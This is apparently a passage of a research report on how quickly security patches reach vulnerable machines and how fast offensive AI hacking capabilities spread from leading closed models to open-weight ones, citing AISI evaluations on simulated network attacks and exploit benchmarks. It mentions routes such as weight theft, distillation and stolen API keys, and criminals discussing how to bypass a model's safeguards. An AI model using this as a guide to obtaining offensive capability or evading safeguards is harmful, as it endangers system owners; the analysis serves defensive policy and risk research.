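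A third model, *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, supports the emphasis on repair. It simulates 260 connected systems in which AI has made vulnerability discovery eight times faster. The risk score is 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with connections between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both. Faster repair therefore works better than separating systems in this comparison, although the paper's abstract suggests that separation can work better. The inputs are invented, so the ranking could change for a real network.

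Records of real repairs count against some models' assumption that repair times follow an exponential curve. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws recorded in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024 and found that very long repair times were far more common than such a curve predicts. Their records end when the project fixes its code, so they cover patch writing but not installation. The repair times are consistent with Lohn and Jackson's Weibull curve for patch writing, which also has a long tail.

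If repair times follow either the Weibull curve or a power law, their long tails make the expected number of exploits infinite under any steady exponential growth in attackers, however slow. The stability condition then can't be met. Because real attackers don't multiply forever, the condition is more useful for identifying the most harmful flaws than as a threshold an organization could check itself against.

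Installation records could be used to test the models against each other. If Lohn and Jackson are right to treat flaws separately, owners should install each patch about as quickly in a month with 500 patches as in a month with 100, whereas the queue models predict slower installation in the busier month. Some organizations may already have the necessary records, since Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026), estimate an organization's effective workforce and patching capacity from the dates on which it found and fixed flaws.

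The attackers' side is harder to measure. Testing the stability condition requires knowing how many attackers are working on a flaw each day, and sensors that count attempts can't easily distinguish a hundred attackers from one busy one. Lohn and Jackson's model needs only the date of the first working exploit for each flaw, matched to installation records for the same flaw. Matched records would also show whether flaws that are exploited quickly tend to be patched slowly.

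### Why is installation slow, and can AI speed it up?

The models take installation speed as given. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) offers reasons for it. The review collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each. It concludes that there is no single answer. Lohn calls the assessments, which come from structured brainstorming and not measurement, preliminary.

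One reason is that defenders need their systems to keep working. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many sectors. Owners who remember such failures test a patch before installing it, and many can restart their systems only at certain times. Lohn therefore expects AI to help more by testing whether an update will break a particular network than by writing the update faster. Software that can be patched without restarting would help too.

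Bureaucracy can also delay defenders. Staff may need approval to buy a tool, stop a program or wipe a compromised computer. Where approval is the slowest step, faster technology helps attackers more, because they are often small groups with few rules. An organization can approve future releases of a product in advance, but it accepts the risk that one of them fails. Organizations willing to take that risk can therefore get some of the five-fold speed-up in the table without new technology.

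Lohn also describes advantages for defenders that none of the models include. Owners can disconnect a system they can't protect. An attacker who fails may reveal methods that defenders then share with each other. Attackers inside a victim's network must use little computing power to avoid being noticed, while defenders can use as much as they can afford. These advantages reduce the harm done while systems are unpatched, so cumulative exposure can be high without damage being equally high.

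Lohn, by contrast, doubts that having the better AI is enough. A defender's AI might find and fix a million possible ways in, while an attacker's weaker AI finds only a thousand. If the two search independently and the million make up 99.9% of all possible ways in, the chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand still works is about 63%. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the chance is zero.

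## How fast do security fixes reach the machines that need them?

Installation is the slowest step for most software, so the models' results depend heavily on how long it takes. Lohn and Jackson's model uses a half-life of 100 days, meaning that half of all owners have installed a patch by then. That is roughly the median for the flaws in the data behind the model. Other measurements range from about three days for a browser that updates itself to more than seven months for some network equipment.

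### From repeated scans to a half-life

To measure uptake, researchers repeatedly check a set of vulnerable machines and plot the share still open to attack over time, which is called a survival curve. If the share halves at regular intervals, two points are enough to find the half-life. For example, if 80% of the machines are open on day 10 and 40% on day 40, the half-life is 30 days. With more points, researchers can estimate both the half-life and the uncovered floor.

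Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, did this for a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt traffic. The developers announced the flaw and released a fix on July 30, 2002. Rescorla found 891 servers running OpenSSL by searching Google for random dictionary words, and tested each one twice a day with a harmless probe. Reading the version number would not have been enough, because the patches left it unchanged. The curve that best fit the first four weeks was

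V(t) = 60 + 36 · e^(−0.11t)

where V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days. The half-life is ln 2/0.11, or about six days, but it applies only to the 36% in the second term. The other 60% looked like a floor.

That floor was temporary. On September 13 news broke of a worm called Slapper that used the flaw. Almost 60% of the servers were still vulnerable, and a second round of patching began, which lowered that share toward about 33% with a half-life of roughly nine days. (The paper gives a decay rate of 0.008 per day, which would mean a half-life of 87 days, but only 0.08 fits its graph.) Rescorla thinks many administrators deliberately wait until an exploit exists, because patches can be faulty and installing them is inconvenient. A floor measured before any attack may therefore overstate how many servers will stay unpatched, though it is still the right figure for the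 day the attack arrives.

### How the numbers mislead

The most common statistic, the average time to fix, leaves out unfixed machines. If owners fix half of their machines in ten days and never fix the rest, the average is still ten days.

The biggest recent dataset is in Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, which analyzes 1.01 billion records from November 2021 to October 2025, each covering one flaw on one machine. The records come from customers of Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning. All the flaws are on the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list maintained by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Between the third and fourth years, the average time from detection to fix fell from 32 days to under 24, but the share of cases still open four weeks after the flaw joined the list rose from 27% to 35%.

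Machines also drop out of a study when owners retire them or switch them off. Suppose 1,000 machines are vulnerable, owners fix 300 in the first week, and 100 of the remaining 700 then disappear. In the second week, owners fix 120 of the 600 machines still under observation, or 20%. The usual estimate multiplies the shares left unfixed each week, 70% and 80%, to get 56% still vulnerable after two weeks. Counting the missing machines as fixed would give 48%.

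Measured patching speed also depends on the starting date, which can be when the flaw becomes public, when the patch comes out, when CISA lists the flaw, or when a scanner first detects it on a particular machine. In Qualys' fourth year, 60% of cases were still open a week after detection, but 68% were still open a week after CISA listing. Counting from detection leaves out the time before the owner knew the machine was vulnerable, which attackers can also use.

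Counting organizations instead of machines changes the result even more. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Qualys, which contributed data to that report, gives a median of nine days from detection to fix. The medians probably differ because Verizon measures the time until an organization has patched its last affected machine, while Qualys times each machine separately. CyberScoop reports that the 13,000 organizations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully fixed.

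Scans from the internet miss internal machines, which tend to get patches later. Qualys' *The Laws of Vulnerabilities*, an earlier study based on 40 million scans, found that vulnerabilities had a half-life of 19 days on external systems and 48 days on internal ones. A study of web servers alone, such as Rescorla's, may therefore overstate how quickly companies patch.

Companies that pay for scanning are probably also more careful than average. When Qualys customers checked their networks for the Conficker worm in 2009, they found it on fewer than 1% of systems, while other industry sources reported 6%. Half-lives across all organizations are therefore probably longer than Qualys' figures.

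### Does the unprotected share halve steadily?

Kandek (2009), in *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0*, used 104 million scans that about 3,500 organizations ran during 2008 to measure how fast security flaws were fixed. Half the cases of critical flaws were fixed within 29.5 days, about the same half-life as in 2004. The share still open leveled off at 5–10%, whereas a constant half-life would have left less than 1% open after seven months.

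The newer Qualys records have the same long tail. The last column below gives the half-life implied by each pair of neighboring figures from the most recent year.

| Days since listing | Open, 2023–24 | Open, 2024–25 | Half-life since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 86% | – |
| 7 | 60% | 68% | 21 days |
| 28 | 27% | 35% | 22 days |
| 91 | 15% | 21% | 82 days |
| 182 | 9% | 13% | 147 days |
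| 364 | 5% | 9% | 317 days |

The share of machines left unpatched halves roughly every three weeks for the first month, then falls much more slowly. Adding a 9% floor to the formula, so that the share never drops below that level, does not account for the slowdown. A curve with this floor, fitted to days 0 and 28, predicts that 11% of machines will be unpatched on day 91, but the actual figure is 21%. A model that mixes fast and slow owners fits better.

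Three extra months of warning therefore help much less than they would if the share of unprotected cases halved every 100 days. On the 2024–25 curve, that share falls from about 18% on day 120 to about 13% on day 210. Under steady halving, it would be higher on both dates but would fall further, from 44% to 23%.

The 9% may overestimate the share of cases that will never be closed. In the 2023–24 group, 15.1 million cases were open after 364 days but only 10.7 million at the end of observation, so some owners acted after more than a year. For 2024–25 the two counts are almost identical, at 47.3 and 47.1 million, probably because the data ended before many of the flaws had been public for a year. If Qualys counts a case as open at day 364 when its last observation came earlier, part of the flat tail is due to missing data. Qualys warns, however, that a short observation period can make the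 tail look better than it is.

### Do busy owners patch more slowly?

Queue models predict that fixes slow down as the number of flaws grows, while models that treat each flaw separately predict no slowdown. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25 the number of cases rose by 78%, and a larger share was still open at every milestone. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the larger open share to volume, saying that defenders closed more cases than ever but the number of cases grew faster.

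The previous year does not fit that explanation well, because the number of cases rose by 145% while the share open after four weeks fell from 35% to 27%. Perhaps organizations still had spare capacity then and ran out a year later, which a queue model would allow. The mix of machines and flaws may also have changed. A year with more flaws in network equipment would have a slower curve even if nobody worked more slowly. A better test would follow the same organizations and kinds of software through busy and quiet months.

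Abbasi, who heads threat research at Qualys, concludes that extra staff and better tools cannot close the gap without a switch to automatic repair, which Qualys sells. The evidence is that in each of the four years, around 60% of cases were still open a week after detection. Verizon suggests that this might be a "speed of light" for fixing flaws, but it can only be a limit on how organizations work now, since some kinds of software have long been fixed much faster.

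### Which systems get fixes fastest?

Programs that update themselves get fixes fastest. In 2009 research that Kandek cites, more than 90% of Chrome browsers and more than 80% of Firefox browsers had the newest version within ten days of release. If the remaining browsers updated at a constant rate, the half-life was at most three days for Chrome and about four for Firefox. Safari reached only 40% in the same ten days, and Opera 20%.

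For open-source software, the patch gap starts before the release, when the fix appears in the public source code. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, looked at 18 Firefox security fixes and found a median of 19 days between that point and the release that delivered the fix. If users still update as quickly as in 2009, about half of them are unprotected 23 days after outsiders could first see the fix. Most of that delay comes before the release. Mozilla has since moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

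Other desktop programs can be patched much more slowly. About two months after Adobe Reader received a critical patch in March 2009, more than 80% of the systems in Kandek's data still needed it, which implies a half-life of over six months. This helps explain why Nappa and colleagues, who studied browsers and document readers, found a figure as long as 100 days.

Companies that manage their Windows computers centrally can patch them nearly as fast as the browsers are patched. According to Xiao and colleagues, a patch sent through Microsoft's Autopatch service typically reaches 90% of enrolled devices within seven days, and devices that have not restarted by day 11 must do so.

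Qualys compared how quickly different types of system were fixed, using 52 exploited flaws with well-documented histories, a sample that probably favors famous cases. For ordinary computers and their programs, it reports median times to fix of under 14 days, but some flaws took longer. Half of the machines vulnerable to Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, were still unfixed after about 18 days, though only 4% were after a year. For a 2023 flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, which has no automatic updates, the average time to fix was 137 days, and about 15% of systems were still vulnerable after a year.

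Servers and network equipment take even longer to patch. The median times were 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for Oracle's WebLogic server and 232 for Cisco's IOS XE, which runs routers and switches. Delays are especially dangerous for firewalls and remote-access gateways because they are exposed to the internet. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that, according to Verizon's 2025 report, organizations had fully patched barely half of the previous year's exploited zero-days in such devices. Tenable, another scanning company, studied 17 flaws in these devices and found that patching often lagged by months.

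None of these studies gives separate figures for phones, industrial controllers or medical devices. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial controllers and medical devices to be patched slowly, because they often have fixed maintenance periods, guarantees of continuous operation, or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. Kandek's sector figures are consistent with this, with half-lives of 38 days in health care and 51 in manufacturing, compared with 21 in services. But those scans probably covered mostly office computers, so the specialized devices could take far longer to patch.

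### Why do owners delay?

Lohn describes how testing, restarts and approvals slow installation. The fear of faulty updates is also often reasonable. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) weighs the risk of a faulty update against the risk of a break-in. That year's OpenSSL fix was faulty because the developers, in their hurry to release it, included a mistake that let outsiders crash a server. They needed two more releases to correct it, and four weeks after the original announcement less than 5% of the servers Rescorla studied ran the corrected version.

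Most flaws also never lead to an attack. Of the 48,172 published in 2025, Qualys counts 357, or 0.74%, that attackers exploited remotely and that had working exploit code available. Owners who patched those quickly and left the rest could be fairly safe even if their average patching time was very slow. But owners often don't patch the right flaws first. Tenable's *What Is the Lifespan of a Vulnerability?* found that exploitable flaws stayed open about as long as all others, and slightly longer in the first few months.

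runZero's Tod Beardsley, who previously led CISA's vulnerability response section, blames the sheer number of alerts. An organization might fix any one flaw within a week, but not while dozens of others demand attention.

Owners may not know what a flaw affects. In 2002 many people confused OpenSSL with the encryption protocol it implements, and some advisories told users to reinstall programs that were not vulnerable. Rescorla suspects that this made the fix look like more work than it was and discouraged people from doing it. Instead of patching, administrators could have switched off an obsolete version of the protocol by changing one setting. Only five of the 891 servers consistently appeared to have it switched off, and more than 90% of the software vendors' advisories had not made clear that only servers supporting that version were at risk.

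Falling behind on updates makes the next one harder, because an owner who is several versions behind has to accept years of other changes along with the fix. About 70% of the servers that had the newest OpenSSL before the announcement got the fix within four weeks. The figure was 30–40% for slightly older versions and under 10% for most of the much older ones.

Some of the machines that go unpatched longest are ones nobody looks after, such as forgotten servers and equipment that staff installed without telling the IT department. A faster patching tool does little for machines that are missing from the inventory. Some old flaws also return because administrators set up new machines from outdated copies of the software. In 2009, six years after the Slammer worm first spread, one company's sensors still recorded more than 70,000 infected machines.

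Fixes reach servers much faster when a single operator is responsible for many of them. By day 27 of Rescorla's study, 71% of servers in the smallest hosting groups were still vulnerable, compared with 15% at Verio, the largest host. Verio updated many of its servers at nearly the same time, which caused a visible drop in the overall share of vulnerable servers.

A vulnerability that scanners count as open is not always exposed to attack, since the owner may have blocked access to the affected part or isolated the machine. Qualys recommends such temporary measures where patching takes months. Their coverage is separate from that of patches, and patching statistics usually leave it out.

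### Has patching sped up since AI-assisted attacks became common?

The large datasets end too early to settle this. Help Net Security points out that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, and Qualys' records end in October 2025. Both do show that patching was getting worse just before the surge.

Patching has become somewhat faster over the longer term. In 2024–25, known exploited flaws had a half-life of about three weeks in the first month after being added to the KEV list, compared with 29.5 days for critical flaws in 2008. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the KEV list, which did not exist in 2008, contains the flaws that owners have most reason to fix quickly.

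On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) then shortened US federal agencies' deadlines for fixing high-risk flaws and let them postpone the rest. Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four of the order's risk criteria. CyberScoop reports that AI's effect on the speed of attacks was part of the motivation. The order gave agencies 180 days, until early December, to start meeting the deadlines. Three days is ambitious, since most cases are still open after seven. The slow uptake of the PHP fixes in October 2026 gives little reason to think that owners in general have become much faster.

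The table lists the half-lives and floors. It labels median and average times to fix as such, because these figures can leave out machines that never got the patch.

| Class of system | Speed | Still unprotected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009 | Half-life of 3 days or less | Under 10% after 10 days | Kandek |
| Firefox, 2009 | Half-life of about 4 days from release | Under 20% after 10 days | Kandek |
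| Windows computers on Autopatch, 2026 | Patch reaches 90% within 7 days | Restart forced on day 11 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Windows computers, Follina flaw, 2022 | Half-life of about 18 days | 4% after a year | Qualys |
| WinRAR, 2023 | Average of 137 days | 15% after a year | Qualys |
| Adobe Reader, 2009 | Half-life of over 6 months | Over 80% after 2 months | Kandek |
| Web servers, OpenSSL flaw, 2002 | Half-life of 6 days, then 9 after the worm | Floor of 60%, then 33% | Rescorla |
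| Backup and application servers | Medians of 116 and 125 days | Not given | Qualys |
| Cisco network equipment | Median of 232 days | Not given | Qualys |
| All systems, critical flaws, 2008 | Half-life of 29.5 days | Floor of 5–10% | Kandek |
| All systems, known exploited flaws, 2024–25 | Half-life of 3 weeks at first, over 10 months later | 9% after a year | Qualys |

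## How fast do offensive AI capabilities spread beyond the leading developers?

Patches take from a few days to many months to reach half of the machines that need them. The comparable figure for attackers is how long a new AI capability takes to spread from the developer that first has it to people who would misuse it. In hacking, the best open-weight models have recently been roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. Some attackers have faster ways to get a capability than waiting for an open-weight model.

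### How capabilities get out

Commey lists ways an attacker who is denied a powerful model can get a substitute. The attacker can develop a model, steal the weights (a model's parameters) or find a leaked copy, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival company to release something similar. Another route is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

If the routes are independent and each has a constant hazard rate, the combined rate is the sum of the individual rates. Suppose one route takes a year on average, another two years and another four. An attacker who can try all three at once needs about seven months on average, because any one is enough. Blocking the fastest route raises the average to 16 months, while blocking the slowest raises it to only about eight. Real routes are not fully independent, since a single release of weights opens the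 same route to everybody on the same day.

Nearly all the measurements concern open-weight releases, because these are public and have dates. Thieves who steal weights have no reason to announce it, and the evidence on routes other than open release consists mainly of claims and suspicions. Several appear in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. In June 2026 the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had built its own version of Anthropic's Mythos. The security firm Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a distillation of two American models, and Z.ai did not respond. Criminals also sell each other stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a hosted model at someone else's expense.

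### Followers catch up with where the leaders were

Developing a substitute for an existing model gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, identify two causes. Machine-learning chips have doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms have halved the computing needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy about every nine months. Together these trends would halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy every six and a half months. That fits their example of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

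Falling costs let more people afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect) and let the same budget buy a better model (the performance effect). If a new capability takes a $1 billion training run today and the cost halves every six and a half months, a company with $100 million can reach it in about 22 months, and a group with $1 million in about five and a half years. By the time the smaller company gets there, a leader still spending $1 billion gets ten times as much effective training as it does today. So large investors keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

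The leaders' advantage shrinks if the task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. It grows if the leaders also increase their budgets. The example holds budgets constant, but the computing power used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010.

Pilz and colleagues also assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. Open weights remove that limit. If the company with $100 million publishes its model, the group with $1 million gets the capability after 22 months instead of five and a half years. How soon small groups get a capability then depends mostly on the best-funded developer willing to publish.

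### The UK measurement of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with similar results.

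One part of the test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

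The other part was "The Last Ones," a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range of four to seven months applies only to GLM-5.2.

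In its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months. If defenders had that long to patch, a fix were ready on the first day, and the patching half-life were 100 days, 13–29% of systems would still be unprotected at the end of the lag. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, 23–44% would be unprotected.

AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it rests on few simulated networks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't carry out a particular attack or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large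 jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Other groups got similar figures. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, but rated its overall ability closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Lyptus Research measured models by the length of the hacking tasks they could do, counted in hours of human work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus found open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of task that models could do also doubled every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones.

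### Running a model gets cheaper too

At advertised prices, a full attempt on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Those are presumably the easier tasks, and a low price per attempt is worth less if the model stalls early on a network.

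Newer models can also do similar work for much less money. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a January 2025 analysis in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Suppose the cost of a given hacking ability fell tenfold a year, halving about every 110 days. An $85 attempt would cost $8.50 a year later. If only a well-funded group could afford to attack a thousand targets at first, much smaller groups could soon afford it too, even if the best models got no better.

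### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and has since published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

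That single success came three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, but average performance suggests a longer lag. Mythos Preview completed the network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Kimi K3's average was closer to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which was five months old.

Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it scored 32% but never took control of the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. One plausible reason is that the public versions of the American models have safeguards against writing exploits, so their outputs contain few exploits to copy.

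Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Customers could use the model immediately through Z.ai's service, but the company decided to withhold the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Two weeks gives defenders little time to patch. If the patching half-life is 100 days, 9% of unpatched systems get a fix in two weeks, and if it is three weeks, 37% do.

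GLM-5.3 was a large step up from GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its size or design. In Z.ai's tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24% to 54% in the two months between the releases. Extrapolating from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would have underestimated GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the open-weight GLM-5.3 later turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

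Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up depends on the benchmark. Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78% on ExploitBench, far ahead of GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can confirm flaws by making programs fail, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But a crash falls far short of a useful attack. According to noze, the CyberGym research produced 759 crashes, from which people confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

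### Has an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

Other developers have probably caught up with the leading ones at attacking simulated networks, though the evidence is indirect. In October 2026 they were still behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines several benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

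The better evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026). AISI tested the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones, and called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. It compared Kimi with Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, so we can conclude that Kimi at least matches Mythos Preview only if we assume that Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview.

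*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports AISI's detailed results. On a small network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. When the models had to break in from outside, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though their average progress was similar. Neither could take over the hardest network, which had no deliberately planted weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had taken it over in every completed run. With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out modest differences between Kimi and Mythos 5. It also did not test exploit writing, where earlier open-weight models were weakest.

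Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But the version that AISI tested still matched the leading closed models of June and refused none of the tasks.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the total cost per success, including failures, was about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second.

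### Four dates, and several different lags

The length of a lag depends on which dates it is measured between. The earliest is when a developer's model first has the capability, which may be before the developer notices. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures from the first public closed model with a given score, and notes that laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier. Another date is when outsiders can use the model through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse and ban users. Once the weights can be downloaded, the developer permanently loses that control. A given kind of attacker may start using the capability on any of these dates, or much later.

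Kimi K3.1 Pro became available as a hosted service in late October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by November 4, which would make the lag for downloadable weights about five months. Few attackers own computers that can run a model with around three trillion parameters. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, so attackers who use only home computers might have to wait until mid-2027 for the capability of June 2026, while those who rent larger computers could have it sooner.

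The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because time had passed. This also explains much of the apparent disagreement about hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Counting from the model's announcement gives a lag of four to five months, well within AISI's range.

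| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months at release | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months at release | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months by October | Lee and Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | Mythos 5 | 4.5 months to hosted access | AISI |
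| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at weight release | Raschka |

### From a benchmark lag to a lead time

Defenders' lead time can differ from the benchmark lag. An organization that could not use Mythos Preview in April had less than the full lag to prepare with it, and attackers may become able to do harm before or after their model's scores match those of Mythos Preview.

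A weaker model can be good enough if attempts are cheap. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time needs seven attempts to reach 90%. An attacker can make up for a success rate one-third as high with about three times as many attempts, unless the failures alert the victim. A larger token budget per attempt also helps. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of about 3 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

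A model can also match another's score but lack one of its skills. Kimi K3, for example, failed to take control of any ExploitBench target. If two models both score near the top of an old test, the test no longer measures the gap between them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, therefore call it a mistake to measure the gap over many years with one fixed set of benchmarks.

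The open-weight lag may hardly matter to a well-funded state, which can develop or steal a model. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute for a restricted model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After a year, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of ordinary defenders have one. Releasing the weights at that point gives the capability to the remaining 39% of sophisticated attackers, the remaining 50% of ordinary defenders, and nearly all opportunistic attackers, who had almost no other way to get it. The rates are assumptions, but they illustrate why keeping a model private delays some groups much more than others.

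Criminal groups that use a hosted model with stolen keys risk losing access when the provider notices, but nobody can cut them off from a model whose weights they have downloaded. Axios reports that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that many of the AI-written exploits seen in real attacks were not very good, and that criminals' skill had not caught up with their ambitions.

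Novices have even more to learn, since AISI's testers gave the models hacking tools and a working setup that a beginner would have to assemble. But their delay could end suddenly, because one skilled person can package a model so that thousands of unskilled people can use it, as with the automatic attack tools Schneier described in 2000.

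## How quickly can a published fix be turned into an attack?

A patch changes the flawed part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see roughly where the flaw was. An attacker can then concentrate on a few lines of code instead of searching millions. An attacker who has the source code can read the change directly, which is easier than working it out from the compiled program.

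Once a fix is published, attackers only have to work backward from it to find the flaw, which might otherwise take them many years to discover. Owners therefore have limited time to install the fix. Those who install it are protected, but everyone else is in more danger than before. Keeping the fix secret forever wouldn't solve the problem, since somebody may still discover the flaw independently.

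Working backward from a fix to an attack used to take scarce experts a long time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, took about two weeks.

### Why has the average time become negative?

Mandiant, now part of Google, has for years tracked the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that, on average, exploitation began a week before the patch was released.

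*M-Trends 2026* concludes that exploitation before a patch is now routine. That may be true, but a negative average time from patch to exploitation doesn't prove it. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs, the average is minus seven days, even though three of the four attacks came after the patch.

The average also doesn't measure how fast attackers work backward from fixes, because it includes attacks that happened before a fix existed. Part of the fall since 2018 could come from more zero-day attacks, or from investigators getting better at noticing them. Measuring how fast attackers use fixes would require a separate average for flaws first exploited after the patch.

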